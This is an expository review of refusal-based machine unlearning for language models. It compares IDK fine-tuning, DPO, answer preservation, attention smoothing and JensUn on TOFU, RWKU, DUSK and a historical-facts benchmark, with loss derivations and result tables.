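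Similarly, when untargeted methods lower the probability of correct answers on the forget set, they also lower it on the retain set. The usual retain losses counteract this by keeping correct answers on the retain set likely, but they contain no term for refusals. Yuan and colleagues therefore argue that refusal training needs a different retain loss.

Their measurements support the distinction. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is an untargeted version of DPO that uses only the rejected answer. After unlearning 10 authors with NPO and the ordinary retain loss, the model assigned the correct retain answers an average probability per token of only 0.32, yet its retain-set ROUGE was 0.53. With IDK fine-tuning, the probability was 0.74 but ROUGE was only 0.01. The IDK-tuned model still had much of the information it needed to answer, but it hardly ever began an answer.

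A made-up example shows how both numbers can be true at once. A correct answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98. Refusal training lowers the first token's probability to 0.30, raises that of a refusal's opening word to 0.60, and changes nothing else. The average over the 20 tokens is still 0.946, but in a real conversation the model outputs the more probable opening word and continues with the refusal.

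Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Preference Optimization*, write that template refusals often cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new training. On TOFU, this seems to describe NPO better than template refusals. In one of their samples, a retain question asks for a true-crime author from Santiago, Chile, and the NPO model answered Alejandro Escobedo instead of Jaime Vasquez.

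In principle, the ordinary retain loss does work against refusals. The probabilities of all possible responses to a question add up to 1, so if the loss kept the correct answer's probability close to 1, the probability of a refusal would be close to 0.

In practice, the TOFU training setup makes the retain loss a weak safeguard. Maini and colleagues average the loss over all the tokens of an answer, so an error in the first token adds little to it. In the example above, the fall in the first token's probability from 0.98 to 0.30 raises the retain loss only from 0.02 to 0.08. Many retain questions also never appear in unlearning. With 10 authors to forget, five passes over the forget set draw at most 1,000 examples from a retain set of 3,800.

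### The answer preservation loss

Yuan and colleagues propose a retain loss that deals with refusals directly. For a retain question $x$ with correct answer $y$, they draw a refusal $r$ from the same pool that the IDK loss uses and compare the probabilities of the two responses:

$$M=\log\frac{p(r \mid x;\theta)}{p(y \mid x;\theta)}$$

$M$ is negative when the answer is more probable than the refusal, and we want it to stay that way. Simply training the model to make $M$ smaller would lower the refusal and raise the answer, but $M$ has no lower limit, which is the same flaw as in gradient ascent. The answer preservation loss flattens out instead once the answer is far ahead:

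$$\mathcal{L}_{AP}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta M)\big]=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{\beta M}\big)\big]$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and the constant $\beta$ controls how abruptly the loss flattens. Differentiating the loss for one example with respect to $M$ gives a weight between 0 and 1:

$$W=\frac{e^{\beta M}}{1+e^{\beta M}}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p(y \mid x;\theta)}{p(r \mid x;\theta)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

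By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{AP}=\mathbb{E}\big[W\big(\nabla_\theta\log p(r \mid x;\theta)-\nabla_\theta\log p(y \mid x;\theta)\big)\big]$$

Because training moves against the gradient, each step on a retain question makes the refusal less probable, as gradient ascent on the refusal would, and the correct answer more probable, as ordinary training would. The weight $W$ sets the strength of both effects.

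The weight increases as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the answer. With $\beta=1$, it is about 0.001 when the answer is 1,000 times as probable as the refusal, so the loss has almost no effect on such questions. It is 0.5 when the two are equally probable and 0.99 when the refusal is 100 times as probable as the answer.

In their experiments, Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the weight change much more gradually. For the same three cases, the weight is 0.33, 0.50 and 0.61. The smaller value makes sense because the probabilities of whole responses can differ enormously. If the answer is $10^{15}$ times as probable as the refusal, the weight is practically zero with $\beta=1$ but still 0.03 with $\beta=0.1$.

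The complete training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{IDK}+\mathcal{L}_{AP}$. On the forget-set question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the IDK term makes a refusal more probable. On the question whose answer is Jordan Sinclair, the AP term makes a refusal less probable and helps keep the name as the answer. Unlike DPO, the new loss doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

### Results on the three tasks

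IDK fine-tuning with answer preservation kept most of the retain answers, and the model still refused the forget-set questions.

| Authors to forget | ROUGE, forget set | ROUGE, retain set | Probability of correct answer per token, retain set | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

With 10 authors, retain-set ROUGE rose from 0.01 under the ordinary retain loss to 0.76 under the new one. This supports the claim that the missing protection against refusals was the main problem. However, the two losses differ in both the penalty on refusals and the adaptive weight, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

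Yuan and colleagues describe the utility as stable, which is true of the total, but the harmonic mean of the six retain-set measures falls from 0.80 with 2 authors to 0.71 with 20. The corresponding figure for real authors rises from 0.77 to 0.81 over the same range, which offsets most of the loss in the total.

The entailment score on the retain set also falls, from 0.92 to 0.63. For this set, the researchers reverse the classifier's usual direction and test whether the output follows from the correct answer, so any invented addition counts against the model. When the model has to forget 20 authors, more than a third of the outputs fail this test.

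Few of those failures can be refusals. A refusal typically has an embedding similarity of about 0.05 to the original answer, and the average similarity on the retain set was 0.89. Even if every other answer had stayed the same, refusals could account for only about 12% of the outputs. The other failures must be changed or embellished answers.

The untargeted method from Yuan and colleagues that trains the model toward equal token probabilities did better here. With 20 authors to forget, it had a retain-set ROUGE of 0.86 and an entailment score of 0.78. A developer who wants a polite refusal instead of nonsense on the forget set therefore loses some accuracy on neighbouring questions.

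Answer preservation also makes refusals on the forget set slightly less reliable. With 20 authors, 1.7% of forget-set outputs still implied the correct answer, compared with none under the ordinary retain loss. The forgotten answers had an average per-token probability of 0.70, so most of the information probably remained in the model.

The loss worked less well with DPO. It kept utility at 0.70 or above on all three tasks, but forget efficacy with 20 authors was only 0.54, compared with 0.80 for DPO with the ordinary retain loss. The model kept its other knowledge partly because it had unlearned less.

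A similar trade-off appeared when the researchers used LoRA, a cheaper form of training that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices. With 10 authors to forget, IDK fine-tuning with the ordinary retain loss had a utility of 0.75. Its forget efficacy was only 0.26, compared with 0.80 when all parameters were trainable, so it avoided over-refusal mostly because it had not learned to refuse. Answer preservation with LoRA had the same utility and a forget efficacy of 0.74, so it could separate the questions to refuse from the questions to answer, which the ordinary retain loss could not do.

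### Removing authors again and again

Yuan and colleagues unlearned TOFU in successive rounds to imitate removal requests that arrive over time. Each round started from the model produced by the previous one and used all the authors not yet removed as its retain set, so the retain set shrank with each round. In separate runs, they removed 1% of the data per round for ten rounds, 5% for ten rounds and 10% for nine rounds, for totals of 10%, 50% and 90%.

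In the series of 1% steps, DPO and the older untargeted methods all fell to a utility of nearly zero at some point, but IDK fine-tuning with the ordinary retain loss did not. This is surprising because the ten steps removed as much data as the single 20-author task, which left IDK fine-tuning with a utility of 0.06. Several small batches of requests may do less harm than one large batch, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

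Answer preservation kept utility high throughout the 1% series. In the other two series, utility declined over the last few rounds, and it was close to zero after 90% of the data had been removed.

The losses came from questions about real authors and world facts, which the training never included. ROUGE and entailment on the retain set stayed stable to the end, so over-refusal on the remaining authors was not the cause. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the adaptive weight, $W$, was. With few retain examples left, the model can easily make all their answers far more probable than refusals. $W$ then becomes very small, and almost nothing counteracts the IDK loss.

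They tested a remedy for the late fall in utility in the series of 10% steps. From the sixth round on, they topped up the retain set to 2,000 examples with random samples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses unrelated to TOFU. By the ninth round, only 400 of the original questions remained, so the other 1,600 examples came from Alpaca. This largely prevented the fall.

The repair doesn't prove the explanation, because it changed two things. It made the retain set larger, which should keep the weight from shrinking, but it also added general instructions for the first time. The model may have recovered because it was again trained on ordinary questions with ordinary answers. Adding more invented authors instead would have helped separate the two explanations. The single-round results make the second one plausible, since there too the model most often refused the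 kinds of question that the retain set left out.

Either way, developers should include general questions in the retain set and keep it from becoming much smaller than the forget set. Yuan and colleagues leave open how best to choose the additional examples.

### A check from 2026

In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the same refusal methods with their own method, attention smoothing. It changes the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. The model calculates a score for every earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Before this conversion, attention smoothing divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$ greater than 1, which makes the weights more equal. For example, if two earlier tokens score 4 and 0, the first normally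 gets 98% of the weight, but it gets 85% at $\tau=2.3$, the value they chose for TOFU.

Smoothing makes a model worse at recalling facts, which seems to depend on precise attention to a few words, but does less harm to its use of grammatical words such as "is" and "the". Zare Zade and colleagues use a smoothed copy of the model as a teacher and train the original to match the teacher's token probabilities on the forget set. They intend the trained model to respond fluently without the facts rather than refuse.

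The table shows model utility for this method and the refusal methods on two models. Llama 2 scored 0.76 before unlearning. Every row except answer preservation uses a KL divergence penalty as the retain loss.

| Method | Llama 2, 2 authors | Llama 2, 10 authors | Llama 2, 20 authors | Llama 3.1, 2 authors | Llama 3.1, 10 authors | Llama 3.1, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
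| IDK | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| IDK with answer preservation | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Attention smoothing | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The plain methods still fail in the same way. For Llama 2 with 10 authors, ROUGE on the retain set was 0.01 for both methods, embedding similarity was about 0.05, and token entropy was 0.95 for IDK and almost exactly 1 for DPO. These scores strongly suggest template refusals, because wrong answers about authors would normally share more words with the correct ones, and gibberish would usually contain more repetition.

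The Llama 2 experiment used the same released model and main settings as the earlier one, and, as expected, many of the numbers agree to within a percentage point. These results show that the finding is reproducible but give little evidence of how general it is. The Llama 3.1 results give more. Over-refusal was a little milder on that model with 20 authors, but the plain methods were still unusable, and answer preservation still prevented most of the loss.

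The rerun also included IDK fine-tuning with the KL penalty, a combination that Yuan and colleagues had not tested on TOFU. The penalty worked hardly better than the ordinary retain loss. The form used by Zare Zade and colleagues weights each token by its probability under the original model. Before unlearning, the opening words of a refusal had almost no probability on these questions, so making them more likely adds very little to the penalty. The penalty mainly preserves the original answer, as the ordinary loss does.

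Answer preservation does less well on forgetting. Zare Zade and colleagues calculate forget efficacy as a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if the old answers remain probable. Answer preservation scored between 0.60 and 0.61 on the three Llama 2 tasks, compared with 0.78 to 0.83 for attention smoothing. These values aren't comparable with the earlier forget efficacy scores, which use an ordinary average. They also note that, in their sample of forget-set outputs, the answer preservation model was the only refusal-trained model that didn't return a fixed template.

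Zare Zade and colleagues combined attention smoothing with IDK fine-tuning and answer preservation. On the 20-author task, forget efficacy rose to 0.87 and utility was 0.76, both higher than with attention smoothing alone or with the other two components alone. Attention smoothing reduces the model's ability to recall the facts, IDK fine-tuning teaches it to refuse, and answer preservation keeps it from refusing questions about other authors.

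They also repeated the experiment with successive removals, but gave every competing method the ordinary retain loss. DPO again ended with a utility of zero. Its average of utility and forget efficacy was still about 0.45 in the series of 10% steps, because a model that refuses everything scores high on forget efficacy. This test did not include answer preservation, so the only evidence for that method's collapse after 90% of the data had been removed, and for the Alpaca repair, is still the original experiment.

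## Real people: which general abilities fall

A model's knowledge of real people comes from pretraining, unlike its knowledge of TOFU's invented authors. Two research groups used refusal training to remove knowledge of real people and then tested the models' general abilities. MMLU scores hardly changed in either experiment, even when a model could no longer answer questions about people it was supposed to remember.

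### Twenty people to forget

Yuan and colleagues tested unlearning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, using real people it had memorised a good deal about. They chose 20 of these people for it to forget, asked it 20 questions about each and used its responses as the forget set. When asked the nationality of the film director Dario Argento, the model also gave his other jobs, date of birth and birthplace. After unlearning, the researchers scored outputs against a shorter reference answer, in this case only that he is Italian.

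Another 40 people served as neighbours. Questions about 20 of them formed the retain set, and the researchers kept the other 20 for testing. This is a harder test than TOFU because the model has to keep answering questions about people who appear nowhere in the unlearning data. In TOFU, the retain questions used for testing come from the same set as the training examples.

The researchers also ran five general tests. TriviaQA has short questions that need short written answers, and GSM8K has school arithmetic problems for which the model writes out a solution. The other three are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

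| Method | Utility on neighbours | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| IDK | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| DPO | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| IDK with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
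| Equal token probabilities | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Every row except answer preservation uses the ordinary retain loss. For IDK fine-tuning and DPO, the researchers tried three and five passes over the data at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They reported the best results, so one badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain the zeros.

Utility is zero if any of its six measures is zero. After IDK fine-tuning, none of the 400 outputs about neighbours implied the reference answer, and ROUGE, which also measures the written answer, fell from 0.78 to 0.002. Although the model refused almost every question about these people, it scored higher than the original on two of the six measures. The correct answers' average probability per token rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36, and token entropy rose from 0.89 to 1.00.

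Answer preservation, which penalises refusals on retain questions, largely prevented this. ROUGE on the neighbours was 0.71 with it. Forget efficacy was 0.82 both with and without it, so the benefit did not come from weaker forgetting. The model's answers did get less accurate, with the share that implied the reference answer falling from 63% to 44%.

Refusals may not have caused that decline. The researchers also trained a model with the ordinary retain loss and no forget loss, using LoRA, which takes less compute. Its utility on the neighbours was 0.48, lower than the 0.53 for answer preservation. Training on a few hundred examples about other people was apparently enough to make the model's answers worse.

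### Arithmetic holds and trivia does not

IDK fine-tuning halved the TriviaQA score. The GSM8K score fell by only one percentage point, or about 13 of its 1,319 problems, and the MMLU score fell by 1.4 points. DPO lowered the TriviaQA score to 0.09 but left GSM8K at 0.72. Answer preservation recovered about a third of the TriviaQA loss.

Gradient ascent did far more damage to arithmetic, with a GSM8K score of 0.27. On this evidence, refusal training does fairly little harm to multi-step calculation. It harms factual recall much more than the untargeted method that trains toward equal token probabilities, which kept TriviaQA at 0.49. That method and answer preservation did about equally well on the neighbours, so a developer who chooses polite refusals over nonsense gives up a good deal of TriviaQA accuracy.

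Yuan and colleagues report that answer preservation gave the best average on the general tests among the refusal methods, at 0.499 compared with 0.493 for plain IDK fine-tuning. The averages are close partly because answer preservation scored 9 points higher on TriviaQA but 5 points lower on TruthfulQA.

The model trained with answer preservation scored 9 points lower on TruthfulQA than the original model, a loss of about 74 of 817 questions. A tendency to refuse can't directly lower a multiple-choice score, so the training must have changed which answers the model ranked highest. The loss disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with LoRA, so answer preservation doesn't always cause it.

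### Does the short-answer format explain the loss?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA scores fall because its short questions and answers look like those in the forget set. They were discussing untargeted methods, but the explanation would apply at least as well to refusals. If a model learns to refuse after any short factual question, it should do badly on TriviaQA and well on problems that look different.

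The scores fit this prediction, but they also fit a simpler one, that multiple-choice tests wouldn't detect a refusal habit of any kind. Three of the five tests are multiple-choice. Only GSM8K and TriviaQA require written answers, so the idea about format is supported by a single comparison. GSM8K differs from the forget set in length, subject and the kind of answer it requires, so we can't tell which difference protected its score. Evaluation software also commonly puts a few solved problems before each GSM8K question, which would encourage the model to answer.

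The LoRA runs provide a better test, because the forget set and the refusals stayed the same.

| Method, with LoRA | Utility on neighbours | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA | Average of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Retain loss only | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| IDK | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| IDK with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

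With IDK fine-tuning, the TriviaQA score stayed at 0.46, close to the 0.48 for the retain loss alone, while utility on the neighbours was still zero. The forget set resembled TriviaQA as closely as before, so a similar format alone cannot explain the drop in TriviaQA. The LoRA model may have learned a narrower rule, closer to "refuse questions about people" than to "refuse short questions". Training all the parameters may have made the refusals spread further.

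DPO fits that reading less well, since TriviaQA accuracy fell to 0.12 even with LoRA. DPO also lowers the probability of the old answers, so the model may have been getting trivia wrong as well as refusing it. Accuracy alone can't separate wrong answers from refusals. It would help to count the refusals among the failed TriviaQA answers, or to ask the same questions with four options and see how much of the score returns.

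The format probably contributes, but the loss function and the way it changes the parameters matter at least as much. The LoRA results also show that general tests can mislead. After IDK fine-tuning, the model's average on the five tests was within a point of the original, although it had lost all its measured utility on neighbouring people. Unlike the LoRA model in the 10-author TOFU task, this model learned to refuse, and its refusals spread to every neighbour.

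### Ten famous people at once

Singh and colleagues ran their experiment on RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark about famous people. They removed knowledge of ten people at once from Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The forget set consisted of several descriptive paragraphs about each person rather than questions and answers. They then tested the model with direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences, using nine paraphrases of each to calculate worst-case forget accuracy.

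They compared existing methods with their own, JensUn, which uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to train the model to output "No idea". The table shows accuracy in percent for direct questions only.

| Method | Worst-case forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | MMLU | Repetitiveness score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.6 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 708 | 0.50 |
| Rejection tuning (IDK) | 74.8 | 59.2 | 63.4 | 670 | 0.48 |
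| DPO | 42.0 | 24.4 | 61.9 | 722 | 0.20 |
| NPO (untargeted) | 50.4 | 38.0 | 62.8 | 738 | 0.48 |
| JensUn | 6.1 | 42.4 | 63.2 | 694 | 0.52 |

Rejection tuning removed very little of the targeted knowledge. The model could still give about 75% of the facts it was supposed to forget, down from 79% before tuning, and on fill-in-the-blank sentences the figure fell only from 91% to 89%. The method also did hardly any harm to retain accuracy, MMLU and win rate, so it would be the best choice on those three measures alone.

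The lack of damage therefore doesn't show that refusals are safe. Rejection tuning had no retain loss here, and when Ishibashi and Shimodaira trained a model on refusals alone, its accuracy on other trivia questions collapsed. A model that avoids this without a retain loss has probably not changed much. Singh and colleagues used the learning rate that RWKU's developers had recommended for rejection tuning, which is one-twentieth of the rate they used for DPO. The low rate can't be the whole explanation, because JensUn removed most of the knowledge at a rate only 1.6 times as high. Still, Singh and colleagues searched over learning rates for most of the other methods, and doing the same for rejection tuning would have made the comparison fairer.

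The results for DPO depend heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest of three rates, worst-case forget accuracy was 70.2% and retain accuracy was 51.2%, so this model too would have looked only mildly damaged. At the middle rate, they were 51.1% and 44.8%. Doubling the rate again, to the one in the table, lowered forget accuracy by another 9 points and retain accuracy by 20. On fill-in-the-blank sentences, the same doubling lowered the forget and retain scores more evenly, by 18 and 16 points.

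JensUn had by far the best balance, but its win rate of 0.52 understates the damage. Retain accuracy fell by 18 points, almost a third of the original model's score. Singh and colleagues think retained knowledge declined more on RWKU because of the training data. Their retain set consisted of paragraphs about ten other people, whereas the test questions cover different people and facts.

Doubling the number of people to forget to 20, with the same settings, raised worst-case forget accuracy on questions to 16.9%. Retain accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 65.6% for the original model on the larger set of questions, and the win rate was 0.54. Forgetting was less complete with more people, but the side effects did not noticeably increase.

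### What lowered DPO's win rate?

The available evidence suggests that refusals did not cause DPO's win rate of 0.20, even though a refusal is a poor response to an ordinary instruction.

Singh and colleagues print one response from a DPO model, from a different experiment in which they made a Llama model forget historical events. They asked for a snarky one-sentence summary of the film *The Shining*, and the model replied with only the title, which is a useless answer but not a refusal. The judge gave it 1 point out of 10.

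The repetitiveness score is a better clue, and it suggests that short refusals alone did not lower the RWKU model's win rate from 0.50 to 0.20. To do so, they would have had to replace about 60% of the responses, assuming that every refusal lost and the other responses were as good as before. A refusal of seven different words contains six two-word sequences and five three-word sequences, for entropies of 2.6 and 2.3 bits. A response of 150 words with no repeated sequences has about 7.2 bits on both counts. Each short refusal would therefore score about a third as much as a long response, and the average over all responses would have fallen from 708 to roughly 430, but it rose to 722.

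Long refusals, or refusals followed by other text, could still fit that score. But the DPO model may never have learned to refuse. The researchers adapted RWKU's code, and the benchmark's published version of DPO uses invented descriptions of the person, not refusals, as the preferred answers. If they kept that choice, we can learn little from the DPO result about refusal targets, and more about what happens when a model learns to prefer false statements.

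The damage was serious despite the high repetitiveness score. DPO and NPO both scored above the original model on this measure, but DPO's win rate was 0.20 and NPO's was 0.48. With ten passes over the data instead of five, DPO's retain accuracy on questions fell to 14.5% and its win rate to 0.13, while its repetitiveness score rose slightly to 726.

Some tests that Singh and colleagues left out of their main results did show the harm. After five passes of DPO, truthfulness fell from 46.7% to 33.1%, reasoning from 37.6% to 31.6% and TriviaQA from 15.3% to 12.1%, while MMLU fell by only 1.5 points. With JensUn, all four scores stayed within a point of the original model's.

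A printed sample from the rejection-tuned model does contain refusals. Asked what happened to Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, the model responded that it had no information on the subject and then repeated four times that it was unable to answer. Such responses can't have been very common, given the win rate of 0.48, but they may partly explain why this model's repetitiveness score of 670 was lower than the original's, even though it had forgotten so little. The JensUn model answered the same question with a correct explanation.

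### Facts that several documents share

So far, the questions to forget and the questions to keep have concerned different people. In practice, the same fact often appears both in a text that someone wants removed and in others that nobody objects to. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give the example of an earthquake in Tokyo that a newspaper article and Wikipedia describe in different words. If the newspaper demands removal, the model should lose the article's wording but keep the facts that also appear on Wikipedia.

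The DUSK benchmark tests this with profiles of 120 invented professors, spread over five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more who appear nowhere else. After unlearning one document, the model should forget only the 12 professors unique to it and still answer questions about the 60 shared ones, who make up five-sixths of the people in that document.

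The benchmark measures this shared knowledge separately, by the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. It also includes a test for social bias and the five general tests that Yuan and colleagues used.

Jeung and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods. Most could remove a document's wording, but they often failed to remove the knowledge unique to that document without damaging knowledge it shared with others. This finding covers the methods as a group, so it doesn't show whether refusal targets do better or worse than other targets.

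However, there is reason to expect trouble with refusal targets, because they depend on the question, and a question about a professor's university doesn't indicate which document the answer came from. If developers turn a whole document into questions and pair each with "I don't know", they directly train the model to refuse even facts that other documents support. To avoid this, they would first have to find those facts and move the questions about them to the retain set. That is easy with 120 invented professors, but much harder with a real person whose life is described all over the web.

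## Obscure historical facts: how the training loss damages the model

The experiments on famous people couldn't separate the effect of a refusal target from that of the training method, because the methods differed in learning rate, retain data and possibly target. Singh and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, training the same model to output "No idea" with each of two loss functions. One loss function did much more harm to the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

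### A hundred facts about five events

The test uses a purpose-built dataset called Less Prominent Facts (LPF). Its forget set has 100 questions about five events: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars (fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain), the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas in Central Asia. The questions include who was the first person executed at Salem (Bridget Bishop) and how many seconds into its flight Challenger broke apart (73).

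The model learned these facts in pretraining, so the test is more realistic than TOFU, but the facts are less entangled with other knowledge than facts about Harry Potter would be. To check that the facts were obscure, the researchers measured the average log-probability per token that the original model gave to the correct answers. It was -1.78 on LPF and -0.52 on 100 questions about four celebrities, or typical token probabilities of about 0.17 and 0.59.

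Every answer in LPF is a specific date, name or place, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. Many TOFU questions can be answered yes or no, so a model that has forgotten everything can still guess right on at least one of several rewordings.

The retain set has 500 questions about neighbouring events, 400 for training and 100 for testing. The two parts cover different events. For example, the training questions cover Apollo 11 and the Sputnik programme, while the test questions cover Apollo 17 and the Mir space station. Retain accuracy on the test questions therefore shows whether the model keeps knowledge it didn't practise during unlearning.

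The main experiments use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters. Training makes ten passes over the data, with five rewordings of each question, for about 200 updates in total.

### One refusal, two losses

The first loss is the KL divergence between a target distribution $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here the target puts all its probability on one token $k$, such as "No" at the start of the answer. The sum then reduces to $-\ln q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability the model gives token $k$. This is the ordinary training loss, so the KL forget loss is IDK fine-tuning with a single string instead of a pool of templates.

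The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, $M=\frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

JensUn uses this divergence for both parts of the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_F=\frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{x\in D_F}\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t};\theta)\,\|\,\delta_{r_t}\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_R=\frac{1}{N_R}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_R}\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t};\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t};\theta_0)\big)$$

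In the forget loss, $r$ is the refusal, repeated to the length of the original answer, and the distribution $\delta_{r_t}$ puts all probability on the refusal's token at position $t$. In the retain loss, $\theta_0$ denotes the original model's parameters. The retain loss trains the model to match the original model's token probabilities, whether or not the original model answered correctly. This requires the original model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but developers can compute them once and store them.

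The KL version replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with KL divergence in both places. Both forget losses reach zero when the model is certain of the refusal, so neither can keep falling without limit, which is what makes gradient ascent so destructive. They differ when the refusal is unlikely. If the probability of "No" is 0.001, the KL loss is 6.9 and the Jensen-Shannon loss is 0.689. At a probability of one in a million, the KL loss doubles to 13.8, but the Jensen-Shannon loss only rises to 0.693, close to its upper limit of $\ln 2$. Near that limit the loss is almost flat, so its gradient is very small.

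### The gradient at the start of training

Singh and colleagues state the difference as a lemma about logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token. The softmax function turns logits $u$ into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. For the KL loss, the derivative with respect to each logit is:

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial u_k}=q_k-1,\qquad \frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial u_i}=q_i\quad(i\neq k)$$

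Training moves against these derivatives. It raises the refusal token's score and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's probability. The absolute values add up to $(1-q_k)+(1-q_k)$, which gives the first half of the lemma, and a similar calculation gives the second:

$$\|\nabla_u D_{KL}\|_1=2(1-q_k)$$

$$\|\nabla_u \mathrm{JSD}\|_1=q_k(1-q_k)\ln\frac{1+q_k}{q_k}$$

| Probability of the refusal token | KL gradient | Jensen-Shannon gradient | Ratio |
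|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.998 | 0.007 | 290 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.046 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.22 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 3.0 |

Before unlearning, the model normally starts its answer with a name or a date, so "No" is improbable and the KL gradient is near its maximum of 2. The retain gradient is exactly zero because the model is still identical to the original, so its distance from the original is already at its minimum. The first updates therefore come entirely from the forget loss. Singh and colleagues argue that with KL these updates change the model so much that later training can't repair it. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, both gradients start small and grow together.

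Gradient size can't be the full explanation, because the researchers train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. If every gradient were 290 times smaller, AdamW would make almost the same updates. This explains how JensUn can learn from a gradient of 0.007, but it also means a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small change to the model.

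The two losses don't even push in different directions. Comparing their derivatives shows that, for a single token, the Jensen-Shannon gradient is the KL gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$w(q_k)=\frac{q_k}{2}\ln\frac{1+q_k}{q_k}$$

The weight rises from 0.003 when the refusal token has a probability of 0.001 to 0.27 at 0.5 and 0.35 at 1. JensUn's forget loss is therefore KL training that puts little weight on refusal tokens to which the model still assigns low probability.

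AdamW doesn't cancel the balance between the forget and retain losses, so this part of the argument still holds. When two distributions are nearly the same, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence. Switching from KL to Jensen-Shannon therefore makes the early retain gradient about 4 times smaller, but it makes the forget gradient about 290 times smaller when the refusal token's probability is 0.001. With equal weights on the two losses, the retain loss then has about 70 times as much influence relative to the forget loss as it had with KL. This advantage is gone by the time the refusal token's probability reaches 0.5. If the explanation is right, the benefit of JensUn comes from the early part of training.

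### What the two losses did to the model

The table compares the original model with three unlearned versions. Forget accuracy is the worst case over all rewordings, and retain accuracy is the average on the test questions. Both are percentages.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | MMLU | Repetitiveness score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
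| KL | 1.0 | 51.3 | 58.1 | 600 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 32.0 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 628 | 0.42 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 625 | 0.48 |

The KL and JensUn models forgot the facts equally well, but the judge preferred the original model's responses over the KL model's more often than over the JensUn model's. The difference of 0.12 in win rate is about three standard errors. JensUn's win rate of 0.48 is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. DPO did less harm than KL, but it left about a third of the facts recoverable. The damage doesn't show up in MMLU scores, where the KL model did slightly better than the JensUn model.

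The difference in retain accuracy is less certain because the test has only 100 distinct questions. In another experiment, the researchers trained without rewordings for 60 passes and scored the models on the 400 retain questions used in training. The original model scored 52.6% and JensUn 49.2%, but KL scored only 22.1%, even though its retain loss was supposed to protect accuracy on these questions.

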